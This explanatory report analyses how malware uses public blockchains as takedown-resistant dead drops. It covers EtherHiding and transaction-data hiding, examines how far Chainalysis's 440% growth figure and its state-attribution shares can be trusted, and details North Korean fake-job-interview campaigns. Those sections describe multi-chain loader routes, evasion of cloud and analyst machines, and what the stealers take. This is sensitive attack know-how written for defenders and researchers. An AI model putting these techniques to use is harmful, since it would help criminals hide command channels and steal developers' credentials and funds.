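# Iranian, North Korean and Russia-linked groups behind the 2026 rise in blockchain-assisted cyberattacks

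## How malware uses a public blockchain

In a blockchain-assisted cyberattack, malicious software (malware) gets part of its code, or directions to the server that controls it, from a public blockchain, the kind of shared ledger on which Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies run. On 17 September 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) that this activity had grown by 440% since the launch of powerful Chinese open-source AI models, and that state-backed groups, including North Korean and Iranian ones, now accounted for most of it. On 29 September, the technology site Tom's Hardware covered the story in *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (Uko, 2026), which also named Russia-linked groups.

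Chainalysis calls the technique a blockchain dead drop. In espionage, a dead drop is an agreed hiding place where one person leaves a package for another to collect later, without the two meeting. Here the hiding place is a public blockchain, and the collector is an infected device. The best-known form, EtherHiding, keeps malicious code in a smart contract, though security companies often use the name loosely for the other forms too.

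### Blockchains, transactions and smart contracts

A blockchain is a list of entries that many computers keep in identical copies. *Anonymity technology in virtual assets* defines it in its most basic form as a decentralized ledger that takes in transaction data in periodic blocks, each chained to the one before. On a public blockchain, anyone can take part in agreeing on the next block, so the ledger has no single owner. In practice, old entries stay in place because changing one would mean redoing every block after it and replacing the copies that everyone else holds.

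A transaction is a signed request to add an entry to the blockchain. Most transactions move coins from one address to another. An address is a string of characters that works like an account number but has no name attached. The sender pays a small fee and, on many blockchains, can attach extra data, like the message on a bank transfer.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes it as code that acts automatically when certain conditions are met. The Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain networks both run smart contracts. A contract's instructions normally stay fixed, but it can also hold data, and its author can write it so that only the owner can replace that data. The data might be a price or a list of members, but an attacker can use the same space to store malicious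 code as text. The network's computers only store this text, which does harm when a program on a victim's machine fetches and runs it.

According to Chainalysis, the attackers exploit the public, permanent storage that Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Tron offer to everyone, without breaking the networks' cryptography. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) reports this in *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고*.

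### Why malware needs a server

Most malware has to contact a command-and-control server, the computer from which attackers direct infected devices, to receive orders and send back what it steals. In *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Raghuprasad (2026) describes this channel as both the backbone of a campaign and its most fragile part. Once a researcher has found the server's address, the hosting company can cut off its traffic, the registrar can suspend its domain name, police can seize it with a court order, and security vendors can block it for all their customers. Researchers can also identify the victims by redirecting the malware's traffic to a machine of their own, a technique called sinkholing.

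Attackers have tried for decades to get around this. Some malware generates hundreds or thousands of new domain names on a schedule and tries each until one responds, so defenders worked out the formula and predicted the names. Other operators disguised their traffic as visits to a reputable site on the same content delivery network, until the large cloud providers mostly blocked this technique. Some botnets (networks of infected machines under common control) had no central server and passed commands from one infected machine to another.

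Another method keeps the server in place and hides only its current address. The malware carries the location of a public record, which security researchers call a resolver, and reads the server's current address from it. If the resolver is a post on an ordinary website, the site's owner can delete it, but nobody can delete one on a public blockchain. Defenders can still seize the server, but the operators then rent another and publish its address, and every infected device connects to it. Chainalysis therefore sees the danger as more durable campaigns rather than more destructive ones.

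### The order of an attack

Attackers usually use the blockchain after they have infected a system. Blockchains typically play no part in the initial infection, Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Bloomberg in a story that Claims Journal ran as *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026). The initial infection often happens through a malicious download or a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software the victim already trusts.

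Next, the malware reads the public record, whose location is built into its code. The device sends a query over the internet to a computer that holds a copy of the blockchain. That computer generally belongs to an access provider, a company that lets software read a blockchain without keeping a full copy. Defenders can put pressure on these companies. The reply contains either code or a server address, often encrypted, which the malware decodes.

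The rest of the attack takes place off the blockchain. The device runs the fetched code or connects to the server whose address it retrieved, and the attackers steal passwords, empty cryptocurrency wallets or operate the machine remotely. Kojusner and colleagues write that EtherHiding turns a blockchain into a command-and-control server. That describes how the malware receives code and instructions, but not how it sends back stolen data, which goes to an ordinary server.

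ClearFake, a criminal campaign that Google follows, differs in that the blockchain query happens before the victim's computer is infected. Its operators break into a legitimate website, commonly one built with WordPress, and insert a short script. When somebody visits the site, the script runs in the visitor's browser and fetches more code from BNB Smart Chain, which forms part of the trap. The visitor sees a fake notice that Chrome needs an update, and clicking it downloads the malware, usually a program that steals information.

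Attackers pay no fee when their malware reads data from a blockchain. The computer that receives the query looks up the answer in its own copy of the ledger and sends it back. Because this does not change the ledger, the network has nothing to agree on and no transaction is recorded. An access provider may log the query, but it does not appear in the public record. Statistics drawn from blockchains can therefore show how often attackers write data, but not how many victims' computers retrieve it.

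A blockchain gives attackers a channel that is hard to shut down, but it also publicly records their changes. To change the code or the server address, the operators must sign and pay for a transaction, which the network keeps permanently with its date. Kojusner and colleagues found more than 20 updates in four months to one contract used by UNC5342, Google's label for a North Korean group, at an average of $1.37 each. Updates do not erase earlier versions, so investigators can recover what the attackers published on any given day. Chainalysis told Bloomberg that this lets investigators map the infrastructure and connect campaigns that would otherwise look unrelated.

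### Where the data sits, from 2013 to 2025

Malware used public blockchains years before the 2026 attacks. Necurs, a botnet that spread through spam, used Namecoin, a blockchain built to hold domain names. A Namecoin transaction can register a name ending in .bit together with the data that leads to a server. MalwareTech's *Necurs.P2P* (2016) cites a September 2013 post in which the security company Blue Coat described a Necurs variant with .bit domains for its command servers. Another security company, Trend Micro, also examined Necurs malware and observed repeated connections to four .bit domains, according to CoinDesk's *Trend Micro Report Finds Criminals Unlikely to Abuse Namecoin*. These domains appealed to botnet operators because nobody can suspend them, whereas a registrar can suspend an ordinary domain, as abuse.ch's *.bit* explains.

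Necurs used Namecoin only as a fallback. Bitsight's *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs* describes how the malware first tried a built-in list of addresses and turned to generated names and .bit domains when those failed. It also used Namecoin as designed, to look up a name, so it is more a precursor of the dead drop than an early example. CoinDesk's headline gave Trend Micro's view of how far the practice would spread, while FireEye, another security company, reported a sharp increase in talk of Namecoin and .bit on underground forums.

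Glupteba, in 2019, is a clearer case of the simplest form of storage, which is data inside a transaction. Bitcoin has a field in which a sender can leave a short note. Trend Micro's *Glupteba Hits Routers and Updates C&C Servers* analyzes a version of the malware that reached victims through malicious advertisements. This version looked up the transaction history of a Bitcoin address fixed in its code, extracted the notes, and decrypted them with a key also fixed in the code to get the domain name of the current command server. The encrypted part was 32 bytes, enough for a domain name but far too small for a program, so the record could only point to a server. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* describes the same mechanism as a backup, with infected machines taking a domain from the latest transaction if the main servers did not respond.

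The ClearFake campaign moved the storage into smart contracts. Kojusner and colleagues say EtherHiding first appeared in September 2023 as part of that campaign. 채, drawing on trade press, dates it to the middle of that year and says the operators moved their code to BNB Smart Chain because the internet company Cloudflare had been blocking their servers. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), also at Google, have tracked the group behind ClearFake since late 2023 and describe its motive as financial. A contract can hold the malicious code itself or a pointer to it, and the operators can change what every hacked website delivers with a single update.

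The first state use of EtherHiding that Google observed began in February 2025, when UNC5342 adopted it in a campaign against software developers, though Google may have missed earlier cases. The group combined a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain with transactions on Ethereum. It sent the Ethereum transactions to a well-known "burn" address, where people send coins to destroy them, and attached encrypted code. The malware found the code by looking up the sender's transaction history, so the recipient did not matter. According to 채, a suspected Iranian operation similarly used payments to a famous Bitcoin address that has no connection with the attackers.

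These payments are probably what Tom's Hardware means by "phantom wallets", a phrase that Uko's summary lists, without defining it, beside transactions and smart contracts as a place where attackers hide data. A wallet is the software or key that controls an address, so an address that receives the attackers' payments but that they don't control could well look like a phantom one. This reading is an inference from the other items on the list. The phrase has no evident connection to Phantom, a real cryptocurrency wallet that Google's report mentions as a target for theft. If the inference is right, the data is stored in the transaction, as it was with Glupteba, and only the choice of recipient differs.

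### How analysts decide who is responsible

Attribution means using technical and other evidence to judge who is behind an operation. Analysts first group incidents that share code, servers, wallets or working habits. They then try to identify the people in each group from evidence such as the language of their messages, their choice of victims and the movement of their money. Determining whether a government directs them is harder still, and shared code alone is seldom enough, because criminals sell tools to each other and copy whatever works.

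Blockchains make it easier to group malicious activity but harder to identify who is behind it. If one wallet updates five contracts, the public record links those contracts and dates each update, but it doesn't name the person who holds the wallet's key. Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analysis company, points out that technical signatures show what happened but not who did it, so its investigators followed the money. Every malicious transaction requires a fee, so they identified the addresses that paid the fees on four blockchains and traced where the funds came from. This can lead to a known thief or to an exchange that has a customer's identity on file. Some operators rent out their contracts, however, so the trail may lead to one of them and reveal little about the renters.

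The same attackers tend to appear under several names, partly because reports mix names for groups with names for campaigns. UNC5342 is Google's name for a group, while Contagious Interview is the name that the security company Palo Alto Networks gave to a campaign Google attributes to that group. UNC5142 is also Google's name for a group, and ClearFake is the campaign. Names also differ because each company builds clusters of activity from evidence on its own customers' machines and draws their boundaries slightly differently. Adopting a competitor's name would mean claiming that the two clusters match, which the company may be unable to check. Google uses "UNC", for "uncategorized", to mark a cluster that its analysts have not yet merged into a larger named group.

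The "Russia-linked" groups in 채's account of the Chainalysis findings are Russian-language criminal organisations that rent out malware. The language a group works in is evidence about its members, but not evidence that the Russian state gives them orders.

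## What the count of blockchain records measures

Chainalysis reported a 440% rise in malicious writes, each a blockchain record that places malware data on the ledger or updates data already there. An operator makes one by storing code in a smart contract, replacing the server address in that contract, or sending a transaction with an encrypted note attached. The count excludes reads, so a record that thousands of infected devices fetch still counts as one write.

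### Campaigns, malware families and blockchains

Chainalysis puts the number of campaigns that use the technique at 15 or more. According to 채, the company tracks the activity on five major blockchains and in more than ten named malware families, which are sets of programs that share code. Neither number measures how many groups there are, because one group can run several campaigns and developers can rent the same malware family to unrelated customers.

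The company names six blockchains in describing the current activity, Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Tron, Aptos and Polygon, so it is unclear which five it means. Other defenders have found the technique on other blockchains. Raghuprasad includes Solana, where operators leave data in the memo attached to a transaction. The security company Netskope describes eight unrelated malware families that read server addresses from Solana, TON or blockchains that run Ethereum-style contracts.

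If Chainalysis leaves out Solana and TON, its daily total is too low. The growth rate could still be about right if activity on those networks grew at a similar pace. Operators moving to or from those networks would distort it, because a group that left Tron for Solana would appear to have stopped.

The total also depends on how operators arrange their data. A program too long for one transaction must be split across several. An operator who keeps a backup on a second blockchain may make two writes for every change of server instead of one. If many operators added backups in the same year, the count would rise even if they attacked no new victims.

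### Two growth figures and their dates

The reported daily average rose from 2.06 malicious writes to 11.1, which is 5.4 times the earlier rate, or an increase of about 440%. Over a full year, the two rates would come to about 750 and 4,050 writes.

Chainalysis put a different number in its heading, a 5.2-fold rise year on year, which is an increase of 420%. Another news site, BlockchainReporter, reported the two figures separately, with a 420% increase over the past year and a 440% increase since attackers began generating malware with open-source Chinese AI models. The "fivefold" in the Tom's Hardware headline is a fair rounding of either.

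The 440% figure compares the periods before and after mid-2025. Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal gives an average of two cases a day before the Chinese models came out in mid-2025, and 11 a day now. Bloomberg and 채 both write that the rise took less than a year, but Chainalysis published on 17 September 2026, more than 14 months after the start of July 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the data stop some time before publication. The state-linked shares are as of the second quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. A count from July 2025 into that quarter covers just under a year.

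A year-on-year figure, by contrast, compares a recent period with the same period a year earlier. If the recent rate was again 11.1 a day, a 5.2-fold rise implies an earlier rate of about 2.13, almost the same as 2.06. The two percentages therefore probably describe the same growth from slightly different starting points, and the second does not independently support the first.

Neither figure shows when the growth began. If writes had increased by 15% every month for two years, with no change of pace in July 2025, the second year's average would still be 5.4 times the first year's. Chainalysis chose its dividing date based on the release of the AI models, but according to 채, the company accepts that its measure cannot single out AI as the cause.

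The starting rate was also only two writes a day, so one new operator who posted daily would have raised the total by almost half.

### Writes and attacks

An operator who updates a server address once a day accounts for 9% of the 11.1 malicious writes that Chainalysis counts per day, so eleven such operators would account for nearly all of them. The operators of the North Korean contract that Google examined updated it about once every six days, which would be 1.5% of the daily total. Those updates cost $1.37 each on average. At that price, a day's malicious writes would cost about $15 in total, so the expense hardly limits how often anyone posts.

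How often an operator needs to post a new record depends on the malware. If a smart contract holds only a server's address, the operator can leave it unchanged until the server goes down or needs replacing. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, analyzed a botnet called Aeternum whose operators write commands into smart contracts. Infected devices keep checking the contracts for new commands, and each one needs a new record. One such botnet could add more to the count in a busy week than a group that seldom moves its server adds in a year.

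The number of victims behind a write varies even more. SiteGuarding's *Cybercriminals Weaponize Blockchain Technology to Hide Malware Distribution Networks* repeats a figure from Google, which found about 14,000 compromised web pages carrying the code of a single criminal operation between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of the largest known uses of the technique thus took place before Chainalysis's dividing date, while all operators together averaged only about two writes a day.

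The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a campaign that planted a small loading program in hundreds of repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When a developer runs or imports one of them, the loader reads the newest blockchain transaction, so the operators can redirect every copy by posting one new transaction.

A write to a blockchain may also never reach a victim, either because the operator is only testing a contract or because the malware meant to read it never gets onto a victim's machine. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12, or 3%, had reached devices in real use. That percentage can't be applied to blockchain malware, which Unit 42 was not sampling, but it shows that a count of attackers' materials can differ greatly from a count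 of attacks.

Jardine told Bloomberg that Chainalysis has not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. The same story cites TRM Labs, a competing blockchain analysis company, which counted 207 hacks in the cryptocurrency sector in the first half of 2026, up roughly 150%. That count covers hacks of every kind and does not separate out the thefts in which malware used a blockchain dead drop, so it can't supply the missing numbers.

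### More operators, more updates or better detection

Ten operators who each write to a blockchain about once every five days would together produce roughly two writes a day. The count could rise to 11 a day if the number of operators grew to 54 and their habits stayed the same, or if the same ten each began to write slightly more than once a day. It could also rise without any change in activity if the operators had been making 11 writes a day all along and analysts had at first found only a fifth of them.

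New operators account for part of the rise. Google first saw a state group use EtherHiding in February 2025, and Chainalysis has since reported a suspected Iranian operation. But counting contracts is a poor way to estimate how many others joined. In an attack that Trend Micro analyzed in May 2026, a single wallet had deployed all four smart contracts.

The oldest of those contracts had been on the blockchain for almost a year by then. The writes are public from the first day, but an analyst has to learn which ones matter, usually by examining malware that reads them. Several of the descriptions defenders used to learn what to look for appeared after July 2025. Ransom-ISAC, an information-sharing group for defenders, says that in September 2025 it investigated a North Korean method that spreads the data over several blockchains. It considers itself the first to have reported the method. Google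 published its account of North Korean EtherHiding in October.

Better detection does not necessarily exaggerate growth. Old updates stay on the blockchain with their dates, so a contract that analysts find in 2026 can still add to the total for 2024. Old campaigns are harder to recover if nobody kept or examined their malware, since nothing would lead analysts to their records, so older activity is more likely to be missing from the count.

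The count can also miss recent activity, because analysts have had less time to find it. Chainalysis has had the same problem with its yearly estimates of cryptocurrency crime. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* showed less illicit activity than the year before, but Chainalysis expected the new total to overtake the old one as it identified more addresses. Its estimates for earlier years had grown by about 25% between one annual report and the next. If the count of malicious writes grows in the same way, the figure for 2026 will rise.

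These errors bias the count in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. Better detection alone could explain the whole rise only if Chainalysis were still missing about four-fifths of the earlier writes after searching back through permanent records. That is possible if entire campaigns escaped notice, but a real increase of uncertain size seems more likely.

Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells threat data and software for tracing blockchain transactions, and it argues in the same publication that conventional threat-intelligence tools can miss activity on blockchains and that blockchain intelligence can help fill the gap. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, points out that governments and police treat blockchain analysis companies as authorities on crypto crime while those companies hold major contracts with cryptocurrency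 businesses. None of this is evidence that the count is wrong, but it comes from a single company, and a second count would be very useful. A competitor with the same list of addresses could repeat the work exactly, because the ledgers are public.

### The state-linked share

채 gives two numbers for the state-backed majority that Chainalysis reported, both as of the second quarter of 2026. Groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the new activity that Chainalysis observed each quarter, and state-linked groups accounted for about half of all the activity it tracked. In early 2024 the state-linked share was negligible. Two-thirds is a majority, but "about half" may not be, so the claim of a majority may hold only for new activity.

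Writes by unknown authors could explain the difference. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, published a chart whose caption describes the share as one of attributed writes, meaning those that Chainalysis has matched to a group or type of group. If 25 out of every 100 writes had no known author, the states' two-thirds of the remaining 75 would be 50 writes, or half of the total. If 40 had no known author, the states' confirmed share of the total would drop to 40%, although some of the unknown authors might also work for states.

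The difference could also come from comparing a recent quarter with the whole history. State groups started late, so their share of all records would be lower than their share of recent ones. For example, suppose the records begin in January 2024, state groups wrote nothing before July 2025, and they made two-thirds of all writes in the following twelve months. At the daily rates Chainalysis reported, criminals would have made about 1,130 writes in the first 18 months. The next year would add about 4,050 writes, 2,700 of them by state groups. State groups would then have made 52% of all writes over the whole period, which is consistent with "about half" even if every write has a known author.

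채's wording compares each quarter's new activity with all tracked activity, which favors the second explanation, while Cointelegraph's caption favors the first. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case state groups could account for less than half of the total by one measure and well over half by another.

Either way, the writes that Chainalysis attributes to states must have grown a great deal if the quarterly share roughly applies to the daily rate. Half of 11.1 writes a day is about 5.5, more than twice the 2.06 a day that all operators together averaged before the middle of 2025. State-attributed writes would be as low as that earlier average only if more than 70% of current writes had no known author.

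The comparison with criminals is less reliable, because some groups are easier to identify than others. Google and several security companies have published detailed research on the North Korean campaign, so Chainalysis has code and addresses to match against new records. A criminal who rents a contract for a few weeks attracts less attention. If criminals wrote more of the unattributed records than states did, a calculation based only on attributed records would overstate the states' share.

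The state share would also rise if a single criminal group stopped writing to blockchains. Magee and colleagues had seen no activity since late July 2025 by UNC5142, the group behind those 14,000 compromised pages, and could not tell whether it had paused or changed its methods. If state groups and criminals each made two writes a day, and a criminal group responsible for half of the criminal writes stopped, the state share would rise from half to two-thirds with no increase in state writes. This can't be the main reason for the change that Chainalysis reports, because the total rose so steeply, but UNC5142 went quiet at almost exactly the point where the company divides its data.

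### How news outlets reported the figures

Some of the loose wording began with Chainalysis, which used a heading about a surge in "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks" although its figure counts writes to blockchains. The summary that Tom's Hardware published with Uko's article also describes the 440% as a rise in dead-drop "attacks". Bloomberg's headline, as Claims Journal ran it, was "AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains", which turns a count of records into a count of people. In the story itself, Matt Haldane writes more exactly of instances of malware instructions on blockchains, and he asked Chainalysis about successful attacks and losses.

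The 440% increase covers all operators, including criminals, although Chainalysis's headline links it to North Korean and Iranian malware. The growth rate for those two states alone would have to be higher in Chainalysis's data, because their share rose from almost nothing.

The accounts differed mainly in how they related AI to the increase. Chainalysis wrote that dead drops had surged "since" the launch of the Chinese models, which describes only timing, though it goes on to connect the two. "Fuels" in the Bloomberg headline makes AI the cause. *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, has a second headline in which unrestricted AI models "have pushed these attacks up 440%". That wording attributes the entire increase to AI, which a count of writes cannot establish. Tom's Hardware was more careful, describing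 open-weight models as "linked to" an increase.

Tom's Hardware also described the rise as "driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors, Russia-linked groups", whereas Chainalysis used the word "leading". For the two states, "driven by" is defensible arithmetically. If they made two-thirds of the 11.1 writes a day and almost none before the rise, they accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. If they made half, they accounted for about three-fifths. Other operators' writes also increased. Even if the two states made two-thirds of the writes, the remaining 3.7 a day would be well above the earlier total of 2.06 for all operators.

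The Russian-language groups belong in that remaining third, along with every other criminal operator Chainalysis has identified. The company's heading names only North Korea and Iran. Listing "Russia-linked groups" directly after two sets of state actors suggests that a third government is behind the rise, but the same article's summary uses the phrase "state-linked and criminal groups".

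## What malware analysis shows about the North Korean campaign

In October 2025, Kojusner and colleagues published an analysis of malware from UNC5342, the North Korean group that had been hiding code on blockchains since February of that year. They write that the group's attacks usually begin with a job offer and have two aims: to steal cryptocurrency, which brings the regime money despite international sanctions, and to spy on companies by breaking into their developers' computers.

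### From the job offer to the backdoor

Someone posing as a recruiter for a technology or cryptocurrency company contacts a software developer on LinkedIn or a job board. Some of these companies are real, but the group invented others, such as BlockNovas LLC and SoftGlide LLC, and gave them websites and social media accounts. The conversation moves to Telegram or Discord, where the recruiter asks the candidate to take a technical test that involves downloading a project from a site such as GitHub and running or reviewing it. The project contains malicious code or downloads it from npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code. In another version of the scheme, the candidate joins a video interview, sees a fake error message and installs malware presented as the fix.

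The test is a good lure because developers expect to run unfamiliar code when they apply for a job. A careful candidate might run the code in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Contagious Interview* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the fake interviewers have persuaded candidates to turn their containers off.

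When the candidate runs the project, a small downloader requests data from a contract on BNB Smart Chain through an access provider. It decodes the reply to get a second downloader, JADESNOW, although Google uses that name for the first one too. JADESNOW then looks up the attackers' transactions on Ethereum. It queries several access providers at once, probably so that a refusal or outage at one doesn't stop the attack. One provider's free developer access was enough for this, despite its strict usage limits.

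The Ethereum transactions contain INVISIBLEFERRET, a backdoor, or program that gives attackers remote control of a computer. This version is written in JavaScript rather than the Python the group used earlier. It connects to an ordinary command-and-control server and reports the computer's name, the username, the operating system, and the folder it is running in. The operators can then run any command on the machine and copy files or whole folders from it.

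In some cases the backdoor also fetches a separate program from another Ethereum transaction. This program steals passwords, saved credit cards and session cookies from browsers such as Chrome and Edge. A session cookie keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one can often enter the account without a password. The program also targets the cryptocurrency wallets MetaMask and Phantom and password managers such as 1Password. It compresses what it finds and sends it to the attackers' server and a private Telegram chat. Kojusner and colleagues write that the campaign has led to "numerous cryptocurrency heists", but they do not say how much was stolen or how many victims there were.

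Some victims may never have spoken to a recruiter. Google connects the same BNB Smart Chain contract to a June 2025 attack on React Native Aria and GlueStack, two sets of components that developers build into their apps. The attackers tampered with the packages on npm, so any project that used them could download the malicious versions.

### The cost of updates and the choice of two chains

The group spent about $30 updating that contract during its first four months. Kojusner and colleagues reproduce blockchain data listing 22 transactions, with an average fee of $1.37. The total excludes the fees on Ethereum, the rented servers and the working hours of the people who pose as recruiters, which probably cost much more.

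The updates mostly replaced the encrypted code for the next stage and left the code that launches it unchanged. One update could also switch JADESNOW to fetching the backdoor from BNB Smart Chain instead of Ethereum, which lowers the fees and makes the attack harder to analyze.

Google found it unusual for one group to use two blockchains for EtherHiding. It suggested that this "may indicate operational compartmentalization", with separate North Korean teams handling different parts of the attack. The malware provides little evidence to test this. One person can hold the keys to wallets on both chains, and the lower fees on BNB Smart Chain give any operator a reason to use it.

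### A route through three blockchains

In September 2025, Crystal Intelligence asked Ransom-ISAC to help investigate an attempted theft. A supposed recruiter had used LinkedIn to offer someone a blockchain contract at a very high daily rate. After a short interview, the recruiter invited the candidate to a private GitHub project that imitated a real e-commerce program. The recruiter urged the candidate about ten times to run it and avoided questions about where the code came from. The investigators recognized the job as fake and copied the project to an isolated machine. According to Ransom-ISAC, the project contained tens of thousands of files, and the malicious code was in a configuration file that few developers would think to read.

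That code is a loader, a small program that fetches other programs. They are stored in transactions on BNB Smart Chain, and the loader uses another blockchain to find the right transaction. It first looks up the latest transaction from a particular Tron address. The data attached to that transaction is a pointer, the scrambled identifier of a transaction on BNB Smart Chain. The loader unscrambles the identifier, requests the BNB Smart Chain transaction and decrypts the program inside. If the Tron lookup fails, the loader reads a pointer to a BNB Smart Chain transaction from an account on a third blockchain, Aptos.

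The operators change what infected machines receive by posting a new program on BNB Smart Chain and then a new pointer to it, while the loader stays the same. When the investigators repeated one lookup a week later, they received different code.

The fallback to Aptos lets the attack continue if the loader cannot reach Tron. The loader connects to Tron through a single access provider, which could go offline, refuse the request or be blocked by a company's network administrator. The operators have to keep both pointers current, because a loader that falls back to an outdated pointer on Aptos would fetch an old program.

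The arrangement uses three blockchains, but the malware programs are stored only on BNB Smart Chain. If the loader can't reach that blockchain, Aptos doesn't help, and the loader's only fallback is a second access provider for BNB Smart Chain. Ransom-ISAC calls the whole arrangement "takedown-proof", which is fair for the records themselves.

Ransom-ISAC also warns that attackers could chain together 10, 100 or even 1,000 such lookups. This would slow analysts down but also make the malware less reliable, because each added step without a fallback is another point where the attack can fail.

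Ransom-ISAC estimates that setting up the three-chain route costs about $1 in fees and an update on BNB Smart Chain costs about 15 cents, compared with $250 to $1,250 a month for conventional infrastructure. This comparison overstates the savings from using blockchains, because the campaign also used conventional servers.

### Two investigations of the same wallet

The three-chain route belongs to the operation that Google described. In December 2025, Ransom-ISAC reported finding 52 pointers from Tron addresses, all leading to transactions by a single BNB Smart Chain wallet. The same wallet owns the contract in Google's report. The wallet first posted a malicious program on 7 February 2025, which is consistent with when Google says the group adopted EtherHiding.

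Around June 2025, the operators seem to have largely stopped updating the contract and begun posting programs in ordinary transactions, with pointers on Tron. Neither company describes this switch, but the dates suggest it. Google's data show 22 transactions for the contract, more than 20 of them updates in its first four months, and the total had reached only 23 by December. Most of the activity at the Tron addresses began in early June, as those four months ended.

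Ransom-ISAC objects to calling this technique EtherHiding and prefers "TxDataHiding", short for transaction data hiding. The distinction is sound, because an attacker who puts code in a transaction doesn't need to create a contract, and a defender who looks only for suspicious contracts would miss the code. Ransom-ISAC also claims, wrongly, that BNB Smart Chain doesn't use smart contracts the way Ethereum does. The two networks run the same kind of contract, and Ransom-ISAC's own December report describes one on BNB Smart Chain.

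Ransom-ISAC traced the fees for the Tron addresses and the BNB Smart Chain wallet to a common source. The activity on those two chains therefore shared funding, and the same people may well have run both, which would weaken Google's idea of separate teams.

### What the malware does once it runs

The loader runs its lookup twice, with different addresses and decryption keys, starting two infection chains. One ends in DEV#POPPER, a remote-control program, and the other in OmniStealer, which searches the computer for valuable data. Ransom-ISAC analyzed both.

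The operators deliver DEV#POPPER entirely through the blockchain. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, and lets them execute commands, upload files and folders, and find the computer's approximate location. It also adds a copy of the loader to two code editors, VS Code and Cursor. Whenever the developer opens either editor, the loader fetches the current version of DEV#POPPER from the blockchain, so deleting DEV#POPPER alone doesn't clean the machine.

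The attackers need an ordinary server to deliver OmniStealer. The loader fetches a short program from the blockchain, and that program downloads an installer from the server. The installer sends the attackers the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords for databases and cloud services. It also installs Python on Windows machines that lack it. The server sends OmniStealer only after the infected computer has reported its details, which makes it harder for an analyst to obtain a copy.

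OmniStealer looks for more than 60 browser-extension wallets, along with desktop wallets such as Exodus and Electrum. It copies data from more than ten password managers and all the major browsers, and it takes the credentials that developers use to change code on GitHub. It records the location of the Dropbox or Google Drive folder but doesn't copy the files. It uploads the stolen data to a server, with a Telegram account as a second route, and then deletes itself.

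The installer first checks what kind of machine it is on and stops if it finds signs of a cloud computer run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or of Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security researchers. Such machines rarely hold anyone's savings, and defenders tend to use them to test suspicious code. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, published in April 2026, describes similar checks in a later version of DEV#POPPER and warns that companies that scan code only on their automated build systems will miss the malware, because it stays inactive there.

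Both programs still send stolen data to ordinary servers, and DEV#POPPER also receives its commands from one. Between June and November 2025, the versions of DEV#POPPER that Ransom-ISAC recovered from the blockchain contained seven different server addresses. Three first appeared after Ransom-ISAC published its findings in late October, while the three oldest became less common. The operators may have read those findings. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the group has opened accounts with threat-intelligence services to check for reports about its own servers.

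### What the code can and cannot establish

The findings about how the malware works are the best supported, because other analysts can fetch the same programs from the blockchain and check the results. Trend Micro separately described a loader that tries Tron, falls back to Aptos and takes its code from BNB Smart Chain, as Ransom-ISAC had found. It also noted that the operators could deliver any of their other malware, including INVISIBLEFERRET, the same way.

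OmniStealer's list of wallets is good evidence that the attackers want cryptocurrency, but it doesn't show whether they have stolen any. The attempt that Ransom-ISAC investigated failed.

Analysts can often recognize the same developers' work even after a major rewrite. In May 2026, Trend Micro reported a version of INVISIBLEFERRET that its developers had converted from readable Python into machine code, so that security software looking for Python scripts might miss it. After unpacking it, analysts found the same method of disguising the code as in earlier versions. Trend Micro attributed the malware to the group with high confidence, based on its methods and overlaps in code and servers.

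An earlier module had replaced only the MetaMask wallet with a malicious copy, but its successor in the new version also targeted Coinbase and Phantom. On Macs it installed an older version of Chrome, because current versions no longer let extensions do what the fake wallets need to do. Another module didn't work, apparently because the developers had converted only part of it. The malware that Trend Micro examined downloaded INVISIBLEFERRET from an ordinary server, so blockchains are only one of the ways the group delivers it.

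Some of the code suggests teamwork. The later version of DEV#POPPER lets several operators control one infected computer at the same time, each with a separate queue of commands. Trend Micro also wondered why the group maintains both INVISIBLEFERRET and BeaverTail, a JavaScript program that now does much the same things, and speculated that separate groups of developers might work in different programming languages. Google proposed a different division, and neither company has much evidence for its proposal.

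Malware analysis can't show how many victims there were. A program looks the same whether it ran on three computers or 3,000, and the blockchain keeps no record of who read the code. The attackers' servers would have a better record, but the analysts studied those from the outside. Counts of infected code repositories give some idea of how far the malware spread, although one victim can infect several repositories.

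The code also does not show who ordered the attacks. Ransom-ISAC and the security company Bridewell tried to identify the group from its servers alone, setting aside what the malware had suggested. They started with four addresses and searched internet scans for servers with the same unusual combination of software and settings. This produced 11 addresses, including the original four, and they had high confidence in six. They concluded that they did not have enough evidence to name a known group.

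Another security company, Aikido, which had reported on tampered npm packages, saw three of the same server addresses. It did not name a group, but according to Ransom-ISAC it leaned toward a Russian state operation, partly because of where one server was hosted. Ransom-ISAC also considered a Russian state operation one of its stronger hypotheses. It suggested, with low confidence, that someone in Russia had prepared the infrastructure for North Korean operators to use.

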